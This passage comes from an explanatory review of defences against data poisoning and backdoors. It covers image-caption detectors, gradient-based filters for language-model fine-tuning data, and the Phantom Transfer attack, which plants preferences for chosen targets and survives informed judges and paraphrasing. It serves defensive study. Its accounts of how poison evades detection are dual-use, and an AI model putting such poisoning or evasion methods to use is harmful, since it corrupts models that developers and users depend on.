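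Detection is much weaker with the transformer, but the defender can find the poisoned data with a ResNet-50 and then train any network on the remaining data. The clean-label attack is still the hardest to detect, even with ResNet-50.

At an FPR of 0.32%, the detector flags about 7,400 clean images and about 218 poisoned ones, so roughly one in 35 flagged images is poisoned. This low precision did little harm when Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most one percentage point, probably because many of the discarded pairs were useless, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available. The ASR fell to 0.6% or less for seven of nine attacks, but it was 9.6% for an attack that used a photo filter as the trigger and 15.0% for the attack with three triggers and different targets.

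Scoring CC3M took 15 minutes on four graphics cards, compared with 4.1 hours for ABL. The 15 minutes don't include the roughly 100 hours of graphics-card time needed to train the CLIP model that supplies the features. On the larger CC12M dataset, DAO's AUROC was above 99% for every attack except the clean-label one, where it was 89.66%.

The number of neighbours matters when poison is more common. At a poisoning rate of 10%, DAO's AUROC fell to 64.88% with 16 neighbours, because many of them were also poisoned, but was 99.98% with 256. Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who controlled the training and tried to make the poison look less isolated, but detection did not get worse. They argue that such an attacker would have to hide the poison in every possible random batch.

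The detector also found a pattern in the original CC3M that nobody had planted. Its highest-scoring images included pictures of a birthday cake, which appeared 798 times with the same caption. The team reconstructed a trigger from this pattern, and it had an ASR of 92.38% on their own model and 98.92% on a publicly released one. Two triggers reconstructed for an unrelated class reached only 45.37% and 13.09%. The comparison somewhat favours the cake trigger, because the search for it started from a cake picture, while the other searches started from random values. Even so, the example supports Khaddaj and colleagues' point that ordinary data can contain features that behave like backdoors.

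### Filtering fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that a defender can spend more computing time on each example. Wu and colleagues tested four existing defences on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on trivia questions with 10% of the examples poisoned. With no defence, the attack success rate was between 95% and 99%, and the model answered about 63% of clean questions correctly.

| Defence | How it works | ASR | Clean accuracy |
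|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | Clusters examples by their internal features | 0% | 59–60% |
| MuScleLoRA | Restricts what the model can learn in training | 0–0.05% | 39–40% |
| DeCE | Changes the training loss | 22–96% | 60–61% |
| CleanGen | Changes how the finished model generates text | 0% | 29–34% |

Of these four methods, DeCE is the most similar to ABL because both alter the loss, but it left an attack success rate above 95% on two of the three attacks. None of the four prunes neurons, although Wu and colleagues mention other methods that remove backdoored weights from language models.

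Their own method, GraCeFul, uses each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change each parameter. GraCeFul therefore needs no class labels or repeated passes. It calculates the gradient for the model's last layer, converts this large table of numbers into frequencies, as image compression does, and reduces the lowest frequencies to 32 numbers per example. It then splits the dataset into two groups and discards the smaller one. This is much like activation clustering, except that it uses gradients and searches the whole dataset at once.

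Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, some of whom also worked on GraCeFul, score each example separately instead. Their method breaks the gradient of the last layer into independent directions and measures the strength of the 16 strongest, σ₁ to σ₁₆. It then calculates how evenly the gradient spreads across them:

spectral entropy = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ ÷ log 16, where *p*ⱼ = σⱼ ÷ (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

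The result is 0 if all the strength is in one direction and 1 if it is spread equally across all 16. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because the model learns both the ordinary task and the link to the trigger from them. The method looks for a gap between low and high scores and uses a fixed threshold of about 0.7 if it finds none.

The table gives results for a BadNets-style attack that poisoned 10% of four question sets. The false-positive rates on poisoned data were calculated from the published detection rates and F1 scores (F1 combines the detection rate with precision). All figures are percentages.

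| Question set | CUBE, TPR / FPR | GraCeFul, TPR / FPR | GradSentry, TPR / FPR | CUBE, FPR on clean data | GraCeFul, FPR on clean data | GradSentry, FPR on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100 / 20.3 | 88.5 / 0.0 | 100 / 8.9 | 20.6 | 47.5 | 10.6 |
| FreebaseQA | 100 / 33.8 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 | 33.8 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| CoQA | 100 / 44.2 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.1 | 43.2 | 22.4 | 0.1 |
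| NQ | 100 / 9.2 | 99.4 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.6 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 0.6 |

GraCeFul is extremely precise when the data is poisoned, but it always splits the data into two groups, so it discarded almost half of the clean version of WebQA. GradSentry caught every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. It also did so in its developers' own adaptive test, in which the attacker tried to make the gradients of poisoned examples look ordinary.

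The attacks in these tests were easy to detect because every one made the model add the same sentence, with a malicious link, to its answers. A plain text search for repeated endings might have found the poison too, so the tests give little idea of how well the methods would detect poisoned answers that differ from one another.

GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 155 million documents would take 860 to 2,150 hours on one graphics card, though full documents would take longer than short questions. That much computing seems manageable for a company that can pretrain a model. False positives are harder to avoid, since even the best rate on clean data, 0.06%, would flag about 93,000 documents. Zhao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and say that pretraining needs further work.

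*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to score all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight graphics cards. It was this fast partly because it calculated gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. The method was used to find data that makes a model less safe, not backdoors. It gives an example a high score if its gradient resembles the gradients of known harmful answers.

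One test used harmful answers from models trained on insecure computer code to try to distinguish 6,000 examples of that code from 6,000 similar examples of secure code. The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. In another test, removing the highest-scoring 20% of the full dataset before fine-tuning lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreaking attack by up to 22% and worked better than asking a language model to judge the examples. A defender searching for an unknown backdoor would have no harmful answers to compare with, but could obtain some after an incident.

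### What if the defender knows the attack?

A language model acting as a judge can read each example and flag anything suspicious. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that this caught all the poison in a standard backdoor dataset but also flagged 6.0% of the clean examples. A filter that looks for unusual word frequencies also caught all the poison, with no false positives.

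They then tested these and other defences against their own attack, Phantom Transfer, which makes a model favour a chosen target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. In the main tests the preference needs no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. After fine-tuning, they asked models to name their favourite religion, leader or country, and counted how often the models named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

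The word-frequency filter and the judge each had a basic version and a fully informed one. The informed judge had the target, an exact description of how the attack worked, and examples to learn from. It detected between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target. The basic judge detected at most 1.2% but flagged 7.8% of examples in a clean dataset, so it was more likely to flag clean examples than poisoned ones.

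Draganov and colleagues tested eleven data-level defences, apparently counting a control that removed 10% of examples at random. The table covers seven of them and shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on data treated with each.

| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
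| Fully informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on real poisoned examples | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures or SPECTRE (lowest to highest) | 56–72% | 64–82% | 49–65% | 30–36% |

The classifier had the unrealistic advantage of learning from poisoned examples for the same four targets, yet it stopped only the attack that promoted Stalin. Draganov and colleagues describe the effect of paraphrasing as marginal, but for GPT-4.1 Mini it reduced three of the four rates by about half or more, without bringing any of them close to zero.

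It is less surprising that the three feature-based detectors failed, because every example in these datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The features also came from a separate, general-purpose text model that had never trained on the poison, so training had not amplified the signal that spectral signatures rely on. None of the eleven defences was a gradient-based filter such as GradSentry.

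The attack also needs far more control over the data than the backdoors in the pretraining study. Its success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, so 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. A few hundred poisoned documents scattered across the web would probably have little effect. The threat is more serious for a company that fine-tunes on a dataset from a single outside source.

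Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, in which half of the 50,000 examples were poisoned. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. They conclude that developers cannot rely on data-level defences to stop sophisticated poisoning, even when the defender knows how the attack works, and should also examine the trained model's behaviour and internals. Questioning the model directly raised suspicion in every test of the version without a trigger, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. It was much less effective against the backdoor.

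Readers of the team's early results on the forum LessWrong questioned how well hidden the poison was. In a follow-up post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, the team acknowledges that some references to the target remained in the datasets and might have carried the effect. In the comments on a related post, *subliminal learning across models*, one reader estimated a chance of about 70% that the effect would survive even if Claude Opus, a stronger model, removed every example it flagged as conspicuous.

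The informed judge's results fit that prediction, since removing the examples it identified left most of the effect in place. But the judge was GPT-5.1-mini, a small model, and a stronger one might identify more of the poison. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human reviewers.
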